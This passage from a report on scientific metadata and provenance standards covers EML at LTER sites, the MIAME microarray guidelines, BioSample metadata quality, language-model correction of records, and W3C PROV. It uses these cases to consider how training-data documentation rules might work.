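One of their examples is a workshop at which ten climate modelling groups compared the parts of their models that calculate how air, heat and momentum move. The organisers wanted to put several hundred simulations on a web portal that visitors could search by model features. They sent the groups a questionnaire in advance, but few spent much time on it, so people filled it in hastily at the workshop. The groups used different words for similar things. On questions such as whether their model's diffusion was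 implicit or explicit, some people guessed, some asked the organisers and some left the field blank.

The answers went onto the portal with their mistakes. Two of the scientists later began correcting them, but in private spreadsheets that they emailed to each other. A member of the portal's team asked for the corrections several times and offered to enter them herself. The scientists never felt the spreadsheets were ready to share, and because they already knew what the entries meant, they saw little to gain from fixing the public version. A visitor to the portal would have found the uncorrected description and learned of the better one only by asking someone.

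When the team demonstrated the portal online in 2009 to more than 25 climate scientists and software developers, within minutes even these well-prepared users began asking what the labels meant. Edwards and colleagues conclude that conversation works like engine oil, letting parts move together even when they don't fit exactly. Similarly, an LTER geologist said in an interview that he would rather talk to people who wanted his data than write its metadata.

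### The case for durable records

Conversation works only if somebody is there to answer. San Gil and colleagues report that the catalogue at Coweeta, a network site whose watershed experiments began in 1934, listed about 200 research projects, and that some datasets more than ten years old lacked critical information. Staff spent three months reading old publications and writing to the scientists involved, one of whom had died a week before they tried to reach him. About half of those they contacted supplied or corrected the information within a week, and about a fifth solved part of the problem. Staff never got a satisfactory answer for somewhat less than a quarter of the projects.

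These figures support Edwards and colleagues, because most of the gaps closed only when somebody asked a person. But they also show that the opportunity to ask runs out, and a network set up to study change over decades will eventually outlast everyone who collected its early data. San Gil and colleagues therefore wanted records that programs could interpret and combine with little human help. They aimed to go well beyond the minimum information standards that other biologists were drawing up, which listed the facts everyone must report.

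San Gil and colleagues' estimates of the staff time needed vary widely. For a typical site that had the technology but had put off the work, a basic conversion took about a month of the information manager's time and a month of the coordinator's. Checking and correcting the records could bring this to about three months each. The Georgia Coastal Ecosystems site needed only about eight days because its database already produced and checked metadata. Konza Prairie in Kansas took three months to produce rich records, then about a year and a half to correct them so that software could use them. These figures exclude the work of collecting the original metadata and running the older systems, which San Gil and colleagues did not try to estimate.

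They also found that motivation mattered as much as technology. About six sites had both motivation and technology, and mostly managed on their own. Around a dozen had the technology but preferred to wait, because they doubted the benefits and thought outsiders would get most of them. About six more lacked staff or equipment. The coordinator usually began with a low-effort, discovery-level conversion of some of a site's records, and later pressed for more. Managers gave EML noticeably more time after seeing charts that compared the sites' progress.

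Pressure within a site could also get researchers to submit metadata. An information manager told Edwards and colleagues in 2009 that he had spent years chasing researchers for their metadata and occasionally threatening them. The site then announced that people who did not submit it could no longer work there, and researchers began to comply. He still firmly supported EML and thought the advantages of complete, structured records were "enormous".

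### EML and its repositories now

EML is still in use, and volunteers maintain it. The current version, 2.2.0, dates from November 2019. The network retired its old data catalogue after completing a new repository, which the Environmental Data Initiative (EDI) has managed since 2016. EDI accepts environmental data from researchers anywhere, though LTER remains its largest contributor.

EDI now requires contributors to its main collection to describe every column of a table, including its type and unit (Gries, Hanson and colleagues, 2023, *The Environmental Data Initiative*). Software compares the description with the data and blocks the submission if required information is missing or the two do not match. EDI also provides an online editor that writes the EML for contributors, and curators who advise them. When Gries and colleagues examined the main collection, it held about 9,000 datasets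 from roughly 4,000 scientists, and professional information managers still did most of the curation.

Gries and colleagues tested these records against 46 published criteria for data that others can find and reuse. Most did well, but few included formal provenance, named the software used, or stated how precise the measurements were. Gries and colleagues say the first two gaps matter less than they seem to, because most of the datasets are original observations and the description of methods usually covers their history. Formal provenance is more useful for datasets built from other datasets. One such dataset in the collection lists the 90 datasets it came from, recording lineage at the level of whole datasets. The missing information about precision is a problem for anyone reusing the data.

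It is harder to say whether this effort increases reuse. The number of publications formally citing EDI data each year rose from 13 in 2013 to more than 400 in 2021. But only about 18% of the datasets had any formal citation, and the count does not separate use by the scientists who collected the data from use by others. Gries and colleagues compared use by subject and length of observation, but not by metadata quality, so their results cannot show that richer metadata caused any of the increase.

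The repositories also need continuing support. LTER still has 26 sites, and the LTER Network acknowledges in its *LTER Draft Strategic Plan 2026-2035* (2025) that its work relies on the Environmental Data Initiative (EDI), at a time of what it calls "upheaval in U.S. science". In April 2026, EDI began requiring users to sign in to see summaries of its datasets, after an attack flooded its servers with traffic. The Arctic Data Center, a repository led by the center where EML began, has firmer backing. The NSF renewed its funding for five years in May 2026, according to the Arctic Data Center's *NSF Reaffirms Commitment to Long-Term Preservation and Access of Arctic Research Data* (2026).

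### What to expect when dataset makers must write documentation

Suppose a law or a funder required everyone who assembles a training dataset to document it, either in a format like EML or in a datasheet filled in by hand. Judging by LTER, whoever looks after the files will often end up writing the record, because the people who chose and collected the data gain little from describing it. That person may not know enough to complete it. The manager in the micromole example was not a chemist, and an engineer who takes over a collection of web pages may not know why a colleague excluded certain sites.

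If the rule comes without funding, this work will compete with the rest of that person's job. Some developers will also have more to do than others. One whose software already logs each step could be like the Georgia site, while one with years of undocumented data would be closer to Coweeta and might find that the people who understood the data had left. Starting early would help, but Yarmey and Baker warn that requiring a standard before it is mature leads to rushed and incomplete descriptions. EML's missing units are an example.

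If a rule accepts thin records, most records will probably be thin. EML allowed a record with little more than a title and two names, discovery-level records satisfied the NSF's requirement, and the surveys counted a site as an adopter after one dataset. Some sites went further, but this took persuasion, help and comparison with other sites. EDI raised the minimum by refusing incomplete submissions, and provided tools and staff to help people meet it. A regulator who wants detailed records would probably need to do both. Even then, automatic checks can confirm that a column has a unit but not that the unit is right.

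LTER was also a fairly easy place to introduce a metadata standard, since nearly everyone wanted it to work and few had anything to lose by describing their data honestly. A company whose records might show that it used the gardener's page without permission has a reason to record only what the rule requires.

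## MIAME: what happened when journals required data descriptions

LTER's sites could put off EML for years because delay had few consequences, at least until the NSF added EML to site reviews. Journals have more power over researchers, since they can refuse to publish a paper. From 2002, many journals required biologists to describe microarray experiments according to a list called MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment). San Gil and colleagues wanted EML records to go beyond this kind of minimum information standard.

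### What a microarray measures

When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it. A microarray estimates how much RNA a sample contains for thousands of genes at once. It is typically a glass slide covered in tiny spots, each holding DNA that matches a known gene. Researchers extract RNA from a sample, such as a tumour, label it or a copy of it with fluorescent dye, and wash it over the slide. The labelled molecules stick to the matching spots, and software converts the brightness of each spot into numbers.

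The result of a microarray experiment is a table with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues (2001), in *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)*, warned that the numbers had no objective units. Most measurements showed only a change relative to a reference sample, and laboratories rarely used the same reference. Authors also commonly published only the ratio of two brightness readings. A ratio of 2 might come from readings of 20,000 and 10,000, or from 60 and 30, which could be little more than noise.

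### What authors had to describe

The standard came from a volunteer group of biologists and software developers, the Microarray Gene Expression Database group (MGED). It has six parts.

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Experimental design | The type of comparison, the conditions tested, and which sample went on which array |
| Array design | The DNA in each spot |
| Samples | The organism, cell type and treatments, and how the laboratory extracted and labelled the material |
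| Hybridisations | The laboratory conditions while the sample was on the array |
| Measurements | The scanned images, the full output of the image software, and the final table with the calculations behind it |
| Normalisation controls | How the researchers adjusted for technical differences between samples, such as the amount of starting RNA |

Unlike EML, MIAME prescribes content and leaves the format open. Few agreed vocabularies existed for describing samples, so authors could write free text or make up their own fields and decide how much detail was enough. Brazma and colleagues called the standard an informal specification for "cooperative data providers" and said it was not designed to close every loophole. They thought that asking for too much would overburden laboratories and that prescribing particular methods would be a mistake while the technology was changing quickly.

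A majority of the group considered the images essential, but a considerable minority did not, and storing them would have taken a lot of disk space. A shorter version of the standard followed in 2008, according to MIBBI's *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment*. The FGED Society (formerly MGED) lists six critical elements, and its examples of raw data are files of spot measurements rather than images. The list also includes which data file belongs to which sample and how the researchers processed the data.

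### From guideline to condition of publication

In the summer of 2002, MGED sent journals an open letter with a checklist for authors. *Nature*, *Cell* and *The Lancet* soon adopted the guidelines, as Defrancesco reported in *Journal trio embraces MIAME*. *Nature* required compliance for papers submitted after 1 December. An MGED board member told *Genome Biology* (2002) that *Science* found the idea reasonable but wanted wider discussion first.

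Describing data and depositing it in a public repository were separate requirements. The Nature journals made deposit mandatory in 2002, according to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?*. Oliver (2003), in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, announced that *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would require MIAME descriptions but be less strict about deposit. The journal also exempted papers that used a microarray only to pick out a few genes for closer study.

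By 2004 most major journals required compliance with MIAME, but much of the data was still on authors' own websites in various formats. In *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories* (2004), Ball, Brazma and colleagues therefore asked all journals to require deposit in one of three public databases and to print the dataset's accession number, its permanent identifier, in the paper. They had not asked for this earlier because the databases were new and submitting data was a considerable burden. *Public Availability of Published Research Data in High-Impact Journals* (2011) examined the 50 highest-impact journals and found that 36 required public deposit of microarray data.

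### Repeating the published analyses

In 2009, Ioannidis and colleagues tested whether other scientists could reproduce the microarray results in 18 quantitative papers from *Nature Genetics*. Baggerly and Coombes (2009) report in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* that ten of them could not be reproduced even in principle. Eighteen papers from one journal cannot give a failure rate for the whole field, but *Nature Genetics* had published MIAME and required authors to deposit all their raw data when these papers appeared, so its papers should have been easier to reproduce than most.

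Missing data was a wider problem. *Evaluation of Gene Expression Classification Studies* (2014) looked for the data from 48 studies in the two main repositories. Eight had deposited both raw and processed data, and three only processed data. Most of the 48 also gave too little information about normalisation and similar steps. In *Transcription Analysis of the Myometrium of Labouring and Non-Labouring Women* (2016), researchers who wanted to combine their results with ten earlier studies could get raw data for only two. Some of these papers may have appeared in journals without a deposit rule, so the figures do not show how often authors broke one.

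Baggerly and Coombes describe a case in which the data was public but its history was not. In 2006 Potti and colleagues published a method for predicting which cancer drugs would help a patient. They compared gene activity in laboratory cells that were sensitive or resistant to a drug, then looked for the same pattern in patients. By 2009 clinical trials were using such predictions to choose treatments.

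For one drug, doxorubicin, the team had posted a file of numbers without sample names or gene labels. To identify the laboratory cells, Baggerly and Coombes had to match the file's rows against a public dataset. They first had to work out, by experiment, that someone had taken logarithms of the numbers, centred and rescaled each row, undone the logarithms and rounded to two decimal places. All 8,958 rows then matched, which showed that the cells' "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were reversed in the file.

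The patient samples used to test the method also had problems. The 2006 paper listed 23 sensitive patients and 99 resistant ones, but the public records for the same data listed 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. If the labels were reversed, a test that looked accurate would recommend the drug to patients it would not help. The original team first replied that the labels were accurate, and later published a correction about the samples.

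Baggerly and Coombes needed the exact steps in order, so a statement that the data "were normalised" would not have helped them. Even naming the method may not be enough, because two versions of a program can produce different numbers. The FGED Society's short list does not mention software versions or code. The guidelines also let authors choose which results to present. *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* (2024) reanalysed six studies of an inherited muscle-wasting disease. Only four of the genes on its top-ten lists appeared by name in the original papers, partly because the papers had used different reporting criteria.

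### What public deposit made possible

Baggerly and Coombes could find these errors because other scientists had put the underlying data in public databases. One of these was the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a US repository that Ball and colleagues had recommended along with two others.

Many researchers have reused GEO data. *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage* (2013) searched the full text of papers from 2000 to 2010 for GEO accession numbers, excluding papers that shared an author's surname with the depositors. It found 9,274 mentions in 4,543 papers, and estimated about 14,000 reuses across PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. For every 100 datasets deposited, about 40 papers had reused one within two years, and more than 150 had within five. These counts are good evidence for the value of depositing data, but weaker evidence for MIAME, because they do not compare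 well-described datasets with poorly described ones.

Scientists also copied MIAME to write guidelines for many other technologies, according to Brazma (2009) in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*, which acknowledges that MIAME had failed in some respects. *Knowledge Engineering for Open Science* (Musen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that one catalogue now lists more than 300 such guidelines.

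### Eleven million sample descriptions

Brazma and colleagues had hoped that standard terms would gradually replace free text in sample descriptions. Gonçalves and Musen (2019), in *The variable quality of metadata about biological samples used in biomedical experiments*, checked how far this had happened. They took 6.6 million records from BioSample, a US database that describes samples from all kinds of experiments, including those in GEO. Another 4.8 million came from BioSamples, its European counterpart. About 2.9 million records were in both.

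In the US database, they tested 60 of the 452 official fields, choosing ones with rules that software could check unambiguously.

| Type of entry required | Fields tested | Valid entries | An invalid entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term from a named vocabulary | 9 | 32% | "HIV_Positive" for disease |
| Choice from a fixed list | 32 | 92% | "Department I of Internal Medicine" for sex |
| True or false | 4 | 27% | "ex-smoker" for smoker |
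| Whole number | 4 | 74% | "Simvastatin" for medication code |
| Date | 11 | 74% | "Jan-Feb 2009" |

BioSample had clear rules but did not seem to enforce them when people submitted records. It offered templates for different kinds of sample, yet 85% of records used a generic one with no required fields. Submitters could also invent field names, and they invented 18,198. Gonçalves and Musen found 33 different names for age, so a search for one will miss records that use the others. Gonçalves and Musen also expected records with a specific template to be better than average, but these were worse in every group except dates.

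Staff at the European database convert some entries into standard terms after submission. About 87% of its entries for organism and 90% for sex were valid. But the database defined only three fields. Submitters had made up the field names for 89% of all entries, and nobody checked what those fields contained.

The problem continued as BioSample grew to more than 40 million records. In *Extraction of biological terms using large language models*, Ikeda, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that only 148,876 (25%) of the 595,177 human samples with a disease entry in November 2024 used a label from the required vocabulary. Gonçalves and Musen also accepted synonyms, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the records had got worse since 2017.

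### Present, valid and sufficient

A field is present if someone has filled it in, valid if the entry follows the field's rules, and sufficient if the entry gives a reader enough information for a particular purpose. An entry can meet one of these criteria and fail another. BioSample accepts "missing" and "not collected" for sex, so these entries are valid even though they give no information about the animal or patient. "Simvastatin" is invalid as a medication code because the field requires a number, but a doctor would know which drug it meant. "Ex-smoker" is also invalid in a true-or-false field, but it is more informative than "false". In cases like these, the database may need a better rule.

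Software can check whether a field is present and often whether it is valid. ArrayExpress, the European repository for this kind of data, automatically scores every submission against MIAME, according to *ArrayExpress update*. Somebody usually has to try to use a description, as Ioannidis and colleagues did, to find out whether it is sufficient.

An entry can also be false without breaking any rule. Every patient sample in the doxorubicin file was labelled either sensitive or resistant, as it should have been. Baggerly and Coombes found the contradictory labels by comparing samples within the file, and the reversed labels by checking the file against public data. Similarly, if the site that reprinted the gardener's page displays an open licence, a company could enter that licence in a correctly formatted field, although the site's owner had no right to grant it. Machine learning conferences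 that require dataset descriptions in a standard format cannot detect false entries by checking the format alone.

### Templates and language models

Musen and colleagues developed CEDAR to prevent people from typing invalid entries. A research community lists the fields it wants and the values each may take, and CEDAR turns the list into a web form with drop-down menus. Many scientists dislike such forms, so CEDAR can also produce a spreadsheet. Because users can easily override a spreadsheet's restrictions, a separate program checks the finished file and suggests corrections. Musen and colleagues describe wide use of these tools but do not measure how much they reduce errors.

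Language models can help correct existing records. Sundaram, Gonçalves and Musen (2026), in *Toward total recall*, had GPT-4 correct 4,800 records about lung, liver and ovarian cancer. They then searched the tissue field for exact terms such as "lung" and measured recall, the share of relevant records that the search found.

| Database | Original records | GPT-4 with BioSample's field definitions | GPT-4 with a CEDAR template |
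|---|---|---|---|
| BioSample | 20% | 21% | 82% |
| GEO | 15% | 3% | 44% |

The field definitions alone did not constrain GPT-4 enough. In one GEO record it entered "NSCLC tumor", a type of lung cancer, as the tissue, so a search for "lung" would miss the record. The template limited the field to standard names for body parts. The changes for GEO were not statistically significant, and the correct answers came from simple keyword rules that Sundaram and colleagues checked by hand for only 5% of records. GPT-4 also introduced some errors, such as occasionally changing a correct "blood" to "lung", probably because the record mentioned lungs elsewhere. A validator would not catch this error because it would accept either word.

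In *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the harder task of identifying the mouse strain or laboratory cell line in each experiment from its GEO record and, where available, the published paper. Its answers were fully correct for 77% of 6,013 mouse experiments and 59% of 3,377 cell-line experiments. On samples of 500, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were not significantly better.

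In one case GPT-4o gave "FVB/NJ", a real strain, when the text mentioned only "FVB". The model had to quote its evidence, and the quotation contained the right name, so a curator could quickly see the mistake. Rogic and colleagues recommend that models suggest entries and people confirm them. The model's answers also exposed 247 errors by human curators, and in at least 37% of those cases the GEO record or the paper named the strain or cell line inconsistently. A curator can notice such a conflict, but may have to ask the laboratory which name is right.

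## The Provenance Challenges and the W3C PROV standard

The doxorubicin file came without a record of its processing steps, so Baggerly and Coombes had to work them out. By 2006, several research groups had built software that records such steps as they happen. Each system had its own format and vocabulary, so it was hard to trace a dataset's history across systems. About fifty researchers met in Chicago that May and discussed a standard, but decided they first needed to know how their systems differed. To find out, they set themselves a common exercise, the Provenance Challenge.

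### One workflow and nine queries

*The First Provenance Challenge* (Moreau, Ludäscher and colleagues) describes the task, a five-stage workflow based on a real brain-imaging experiment. The workflow starts with four three-dimensional brain scans and a reference scan.

1. A program called align_warp compares each scan with the reference and calculates how to move and reshape it to match.
2. Reslice applies those changes and produces a new version of each scan.
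3. Softmean averages the four new scans.
4. Slicer takes a flat slice through the centre of the average in each of three directions.
5. Convert turns the slices into ordinary image files, named Atlas X Graphic, Atlas Y Graphic and Atlas Z Graphic.

Teams could run the real programs or dummies that passed along files the organisers supplied, since the exercise was about the records. Each team then tried to answer nine queries from its own record. The most basic was "Find the process that led to Atlas X Graphic". Another was to find every run of align_warp with a particular setting "that ran on a Monday". In a third, an imaginary user runs the workflow twice, replacing convert with two programs the second time, and the team must "find the differences between the two workflow runs".

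The organisers counted 17 teams in their preprint but 16 in the abstract of the published version, *The first Provenance Challenge* (2008). Most teams could handle all nine queries, but the organisers did not know whether the teams' answers agreed. Some of the queries were ambiguous. One asked for the history of Atlas X Graphic without anything "prior to the averaging", and a team could reasonably include or omit the scans that went into the average. The teams also used different terms for similar things, so at the workshop that September they agreed to write glossaries and link their terms to each other's.

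The records differed greatly in their level of detail. Harvard's system, PASS, is a modified version of Linux that records what programs do with files. *Towards Query Interoperability*, by Braun, Seltzer and colleagues, reports that PASS's record of the challenge workflow contained 5,479 objects, or 42,252 counting each version separately. The organisers' diagram has 15 program runs and 30 data items. According to the workshop notes on the Provenance Challenge wiki, participants saw advantages in both approaches. A detailed record may contain the answer to a question nobody has thought of yet, but finding it takes much more work.

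All the teams agreed that their systems represented history as a graph, with data and steps as nodes and dependencies as arrows. Someone pointed out that this might be only because the organisers had given them a workflow, which is already a graph.

### From exchanging records to a standard

Fourteen teams took part in the second challenge, which ended in June 2007 and tested whether one system could use another's records. The organisers divided the workflow into three parts, and each team published a separate record of each part. The Provenance Challenge instructions then required a team to download records of the three parts from different teams, combine them, and run the queries as if its own software had recorded everything. The organisers had reworded the queries to remove the ambiguities.

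Exchanging provenance records turned out to be fairly easy. Some systems mainly recorded steps and others mainly recorded dependences between data items, but each kind of record contained enough information to convert it into the other. The recurring problem was that two systems would give the same scan different identifiers, and somebody had to work out that these referred to the same scan. Teams used or suggested remedies such as comparing hashes of the files' contents or asking the user.

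The exercise may have made this problem look worse than it was. In practice, one system would have to pass the scan to the next, which might settle some of the naming. The Provenance Challenge summary also attributes some of the ease of exchange to the teams' shared knowledge of the workflow, which an outsider reading a company's records would not have.

The discussions led to a shared format, the Open Provenance Model (OPM), with three kinds of node called artifacts, processes and agents. In its classic example, the flour, water, eggs and finished cake are artifacts, baking is a process, and the chef is an agent. The third challenge tested OPM in 2009 with a workflow that loads files from a telescope survey into a database. *The third provenance challenge on using the open provenance model for interoperability* reports that fourteen teams exported their records as OPM and imported other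 teams' records.

Meanwhile, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) had set up the group whose 2010 report contains the BlogAgg example. According to *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015), this group compared the existing vocabularies and found that many shared core concepts despite their different purposes. It recommended a standard, and a W3C working group began in April 2011. Moreau and Groth then ended the challenge series early, in *The Fourth and Last Provenance Challenge*, because the same people could not keep up both the challenges and the standards work. After two years, 152 teleconferences and 8,820 public emails, the working group published PROV in April 2013.

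### The training pipeline as a PROV graph

PROV also has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing of any kind, such as a web page, a dataset or a model. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that has some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. The links between nodes have past-tense names because PROV describes what happened rather than what should happen. Most links point from later things to earlier ones.

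In the example pipeline, the crawl is an activity that *used* the gardener's page. The saved page *wasGeneratedBy* the crawl, and it *wasDerivedFrom* the gardener's page because its content came from there. The gardener's page *wasAttributedTo* the gardener, who is responsible for it. The labelling step *wasAssociatedWith* the contract worker, who *actedOnBehalfOf* the company. The table lists all the pipeline's links except those for the crawl of the reprint, which have the same form.

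| Step | From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crawl | Crawl | used | Gardener's page |
| | Saved page | wasGeneratedBy | Crawl |
| | Saved page | wasDerivedFrom | Gardener's page |
| | Gardener's page | wasAttributedTo | Gardener |
| 2. Filter | Scoring program | wasDerivedFrom | Encyclopedia articles |
| | Filter run | used | Saved page, saved reprint, scoring program |
| | List of accepted pages | wasGeneratedBy | Filter run |
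| 3. Deduplication | Deduplication run | used | List of accepted pages, saved page, saved reprint |
| | Training text | wasGeneratedBy | Deduplication run |
| | Training text | wasDerivedFrom | Saved reprint |
| 4. Labelling | Labelling | used | Training text |
| | Label | wasGeneratedBy | Labelling |
| | Labelling | wasAssociatedWith | Contract worker |
| | Contract worker | actedOnBehalfOf | Company |
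| | Label | wasAttributedTo | Contract worker |
| 5. Training | Training run | used | Training text, label |
| | Model | wasGeneratedBy | Training run |

Derivation needs its own link because an activity can use something without copying it into every output. The deduplication run used both saved pages, but the training text came only from the reprint. Someone can follow the graph's arrows from the training text back through deduplication, the list of accepted pages and the filter to the scoring program, and then to the encyclopedia articles that program came from.

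The label is a separate entity from the text. If the company treated the labelled page as one entity and attributed it to the contract worker, the record would list the worker as responsible for the gardener's text.

The gardener may edit the page after 3 March, so it may no longer match the copy the crawler saved. OPM required a separate node for each state of the page. The PROV working group thought this was too demanding for someone who only wanted to state who wrote a web page, so a PROV entity can change over time. When the exact version matters, the company can add an entity for the page as it was on 3 March and link it to the general one with *specializationOf*.

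The filter used settings that somebody chose, such as a minimum length. In PROV, a set of instructions like this is a plan. The company would record that its data team was associated with the filter run and followed version 4 of the settings file. The PROV record only points to the file, because PROV has no terms for describing the file's contents.

PROV can also record who is responsible for the provenance record itself. A bundle is a named set of PROV statements that counts as an entity, so it can have its own author and date. The data team's bundle might attribute the reprint to the owner of the site where the crawler found it. In September the gardener could supply another bundle stating that the reprint was derived from the gardener's page. PROV allows contradictory bundles like these to coexist, since there may be no single authoritative account. The bundles identify who made each claim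 without establishing which is correct.

### What the gardener and the auditor can find out

The gardener wants to know whether the pruning text is in the dataset under any address. An employee can start at the gardener's page and find the saved page derived from it, but nothing was derived from the saved page. Anyone who follows only the derivation links will again wrongly conclude that the text is not there. The employee has to notice that the deduplication run used the saved page, and then look at what that run generated.

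This works in a graph with two pages. In a real pipeline, one deduplication run might use billions of pages, and the search would lead to every text that survived. The company could avoid this by recording a small activity for each group of matching pages. PROV has no standard way to show that these activities are parts of one run, because the working group found little earlier work on dividing activities into parts and worried about overlapping with workflow standards. The group suggested borrowing the "has part" relation from Dublin Core.

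Alternatively, the company could connect the two saved pages directly. It would do better to define its own link for near-duplicates than to use PROV's *alternateOf*, which links two versions or descriptions of the same thing. Under PROV's rules, if page A is an alternate of B, and B of C, then A is an alternate of C. But small differences between near-duplicates can add up along a chain until the last page has little in common with the first. If the company used *alternateOf* for every near match, its records could end up linking unrelated pages as versions of the same text.

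Derivation, by contrast, does not carry over automatically. The working group could not agree that it should, because in some examples it was not obvious that the link would hold along a chain. Even if the company adds a record that the model was derived from the training text, software that follows the standard cannot infer that the model was derived from the reprint. The company or an auditor can choose to treat the model as derived from the reprint.

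The auditor wants to know whether the company did what its documentation describes. The auditor can use the graph to answer several parts of this question if the record is accurate and complete.

| The auditor's question | What the graph contains | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which settings did the filter use? | The plan that the data team followed | Whether the program really ran with that file |
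| Who did the labelling, and for whom? | The contract worker, acting on behalf of the company | Whether the worker had any say in the choice of labels |
| Did labelling finish before training began? | Start and end times for both, if the company recorded them | Whether the clocks were right |
| What affected the selection of pages? | The scoring program and the encyclopedia articles | Whether the company left anything out |

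The link between an activity and its agents is also weaker than an auditor might like. The 2010 group had asked for a way to state that an agent controlled an activity, but the working group chose the looser *wasAssociatedWith*. For a play, this could apply to the director, an actor, the funder or someone in the audience. A record can add a role such as "supervisor", but PROV has no fixed list of roles, so two companies may use the same word differently.

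### What the working group left out

Much of the early work on provenance came from scientific workflow systems, which have their own terms for tasks and the connections between them. PROV includes none of these terms. Moreau and colleagues say this is because PROV describes the past, whereas a workflow specifies what should happen and might never run, and because the W3C had told the group not to get into the details of plans and workflows. Others later extended PROV with terms for workflow structures.

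The group's instructions also suggested covering Creative Commons licences and a way to identify people online, but the group did neither. So a regulator checking whether the company had the right to use the gardener's page will need a licence field from another vocabulary. PROV records can include terms from other vocabularies, as Gil and Miles do with Dublin Core titles.

More importantly for accountability, a record can satisfy every PROV rule and still be false. The standard calls such a record "valid", though Moreau and colleagues acknowledge that a logician would call it consistent. A validating program adds statements that follow from those already in the record, then checks for contradictions. It rejects a record in which a chart and a dataset were each derived from the other. But their example record, in which a civil servant named Edith publishes a dataset for the government, would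 stay valid if someone added that the government also acted on Edith's behalf. It would also be valid if Edith and the dataset did not exist.

The group left the rules this loose partly on purpose. It adopted a constraint only if there was a plausible reason for it and nobody could think of a sensible counterexample. It also wanted people to be able to publish what it called "scruffy" provenance, such as a single statement that Bob wrote a page, without learning the rules. As with EML, conforming to the standard therefore guarantees very little detail. A company could use PROV correctly by publishing one line that attributes its whole dataset to itself.

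Security was outside the group's scope, so PROV has no method for signing a record or detecting later changes to it. An ordinary digital signature can protect a file, but the same PROV statements can be written in several formats, and converting the file would break the signature. Signing the statements themselves would require an agreed standard form, which nobody had defined for this purpose. Moreau and colleagues also expected that spammers might publish fake provenance if many tools came to rely on it.

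### Whether shared terms make records comparable

Critics can argue that a format this general only makes records look compatible. Braun and colleagues found this problem with OPM when they tried to load records from PASS into PLUS, a provenance system built by the research organisation MITRE. Both systems conformed to OPM, but PASS recorded whether an object was a file or a running program only in the object's first version, which an OPM record could omit. PASS also listed the program that ran as another input file, so it was hard to determine in PLUS what activity had taken place. Braun and colleagues found it impossible to query records properly across the two systems unless they already knew the workflow well. This supports the organisers' suspicion that shared knowledge had helped the teams in 2007.

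Their experiment used PROV's predecessor. PROV has better ways to connect versions of the same thing, but it still does not specify how detailed a record should be or make two organisations use the same identifier for the same page. *ProvMark* (2019) compares how three recording systems, SPADE, CamFlow and OPUS, represent a single instruction to rename a file, and their graphs have clearly different structures. Some of these systems also work at different levels of the computer, so one may not capture information that another records, and a common format cannot restore it.

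The defence is that the working group wanted a common language for exchanging provenance between systems that would keep their own internal formats, and never set out to make records comparable in this way. It therefore standardised a small core that covered common cases and left communities to extend it. It also refused on principle to standardise anything beyond the state of the art. For example, after a long debate over whether to include detailed rules for collections of data, members published them as a separate note without the status of a standard.

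Adding more to the model might not have helped. In the second challenge, the team behind the VisTrails workflow system successfully queried records from two other teams. VisTrails' *Second provenance challenge* reports that one team's records were easy to use because their format was simple, while Southampton's more general model was harder to use because it had many levels of nesting and abstraction.

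The defence is reasonable for a standard meant to serve newspapers, laboratories and government agencies. But it does not help an auditor compare two companies' training data, because both could publish correct PROV at different levels of detail and under different names. The companies would first have to agree on a narrower set of rules, such as one entity per web page and a required link from every discarded duplicate to the page that replaced it. PROV has terms for most of this, but somebody would have to write the rules and check that companies follow them.

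### Adoption

PROV quickly became the common reference point for people working on provenance. In W3C's *Paul Groth and Luc Moreau on Provenance*, a 2013 interview, Moreau mentions at least ten earlier vocabularies and says that most of the people working on older models were moving to PROV or extending it. Several of those vocabularies became extensions of PROV, and the Dublin Core initiative recommended a mapping between its terms and PROV's.

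The working group catalogued 66 applications before the standard was final. One was a NASA prototype that would add provenance to the US National Climate Assessment, a report that draws on data from many systems. The W3C requires evidence that developers can implement a standard before approving it, so the group had a reason to collect as many examples as it could. Some of the 66 were academic projects, and the total does not measure how many people went on to use the applications.

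Researchers were still building on PROV ten years later, in 2023, when Chapman and colleagues chose it for their tool that records changes to individual table cells. But few of the ecological datasets that Gries and colleagues examined that year had formal provenance of any kind, though most had little processing to record. PROV is easier to adopt where software already runs every step and can record it automatically.

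## Recording provenance automatically in workflows and model training

PROV can describe a run but does not specify which software should write the description. A workflow engine, the operating system or the program itself can write it during the run, and each captures some things that the others miss.

### Three places to make the record

A workflow engine runs programs according to a plan, so it can record every step under the name its users gave it, with the settings and the data passed along. It does not record anything that happens outside the plan. *Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues) describes a researcher who runs the brain-imaging workflow from the first Provenance Challenge on the Kepler engine on Monday. On Tuesday a colleague changes an input file on a shared server. On Wednesday the workflow gives a different result, but Kepler's records of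 the two runs look the same.

PASS, a version of Linux modified at Harvard, records provenance in the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files and start other programs. Users therefore don't have to change their programs or remember to log anything. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a user who sorts the lines of file a and saves them as file b. PASS records the command, an identifier for that version of a, the libraries the sorting program loaded, the version of Linux and the user's settings. One of those settings determines alphabetical order, so someone can use the record to find out why the same command on the same file gave two different results.

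PASS also records a lot that most users don't want. The sorted file's history unexpectedly included "mount", a program that attaches disks, because a standard library had read a list that "mount" maintains. Holland, Seltzer and colleagues (2007) report in *PASSing the provenance challenge* that the simplest challenge query returned over five megabytes of text, even after their software had removed more than 68,000 redundant objects. Comparing two runs gave about 11,000 lines of differences, some of them from the text editor used to change the script. Holland and colleagues still think discarding everything outside the workflow would be a mistake, because mysterious faults often come from a changed library.

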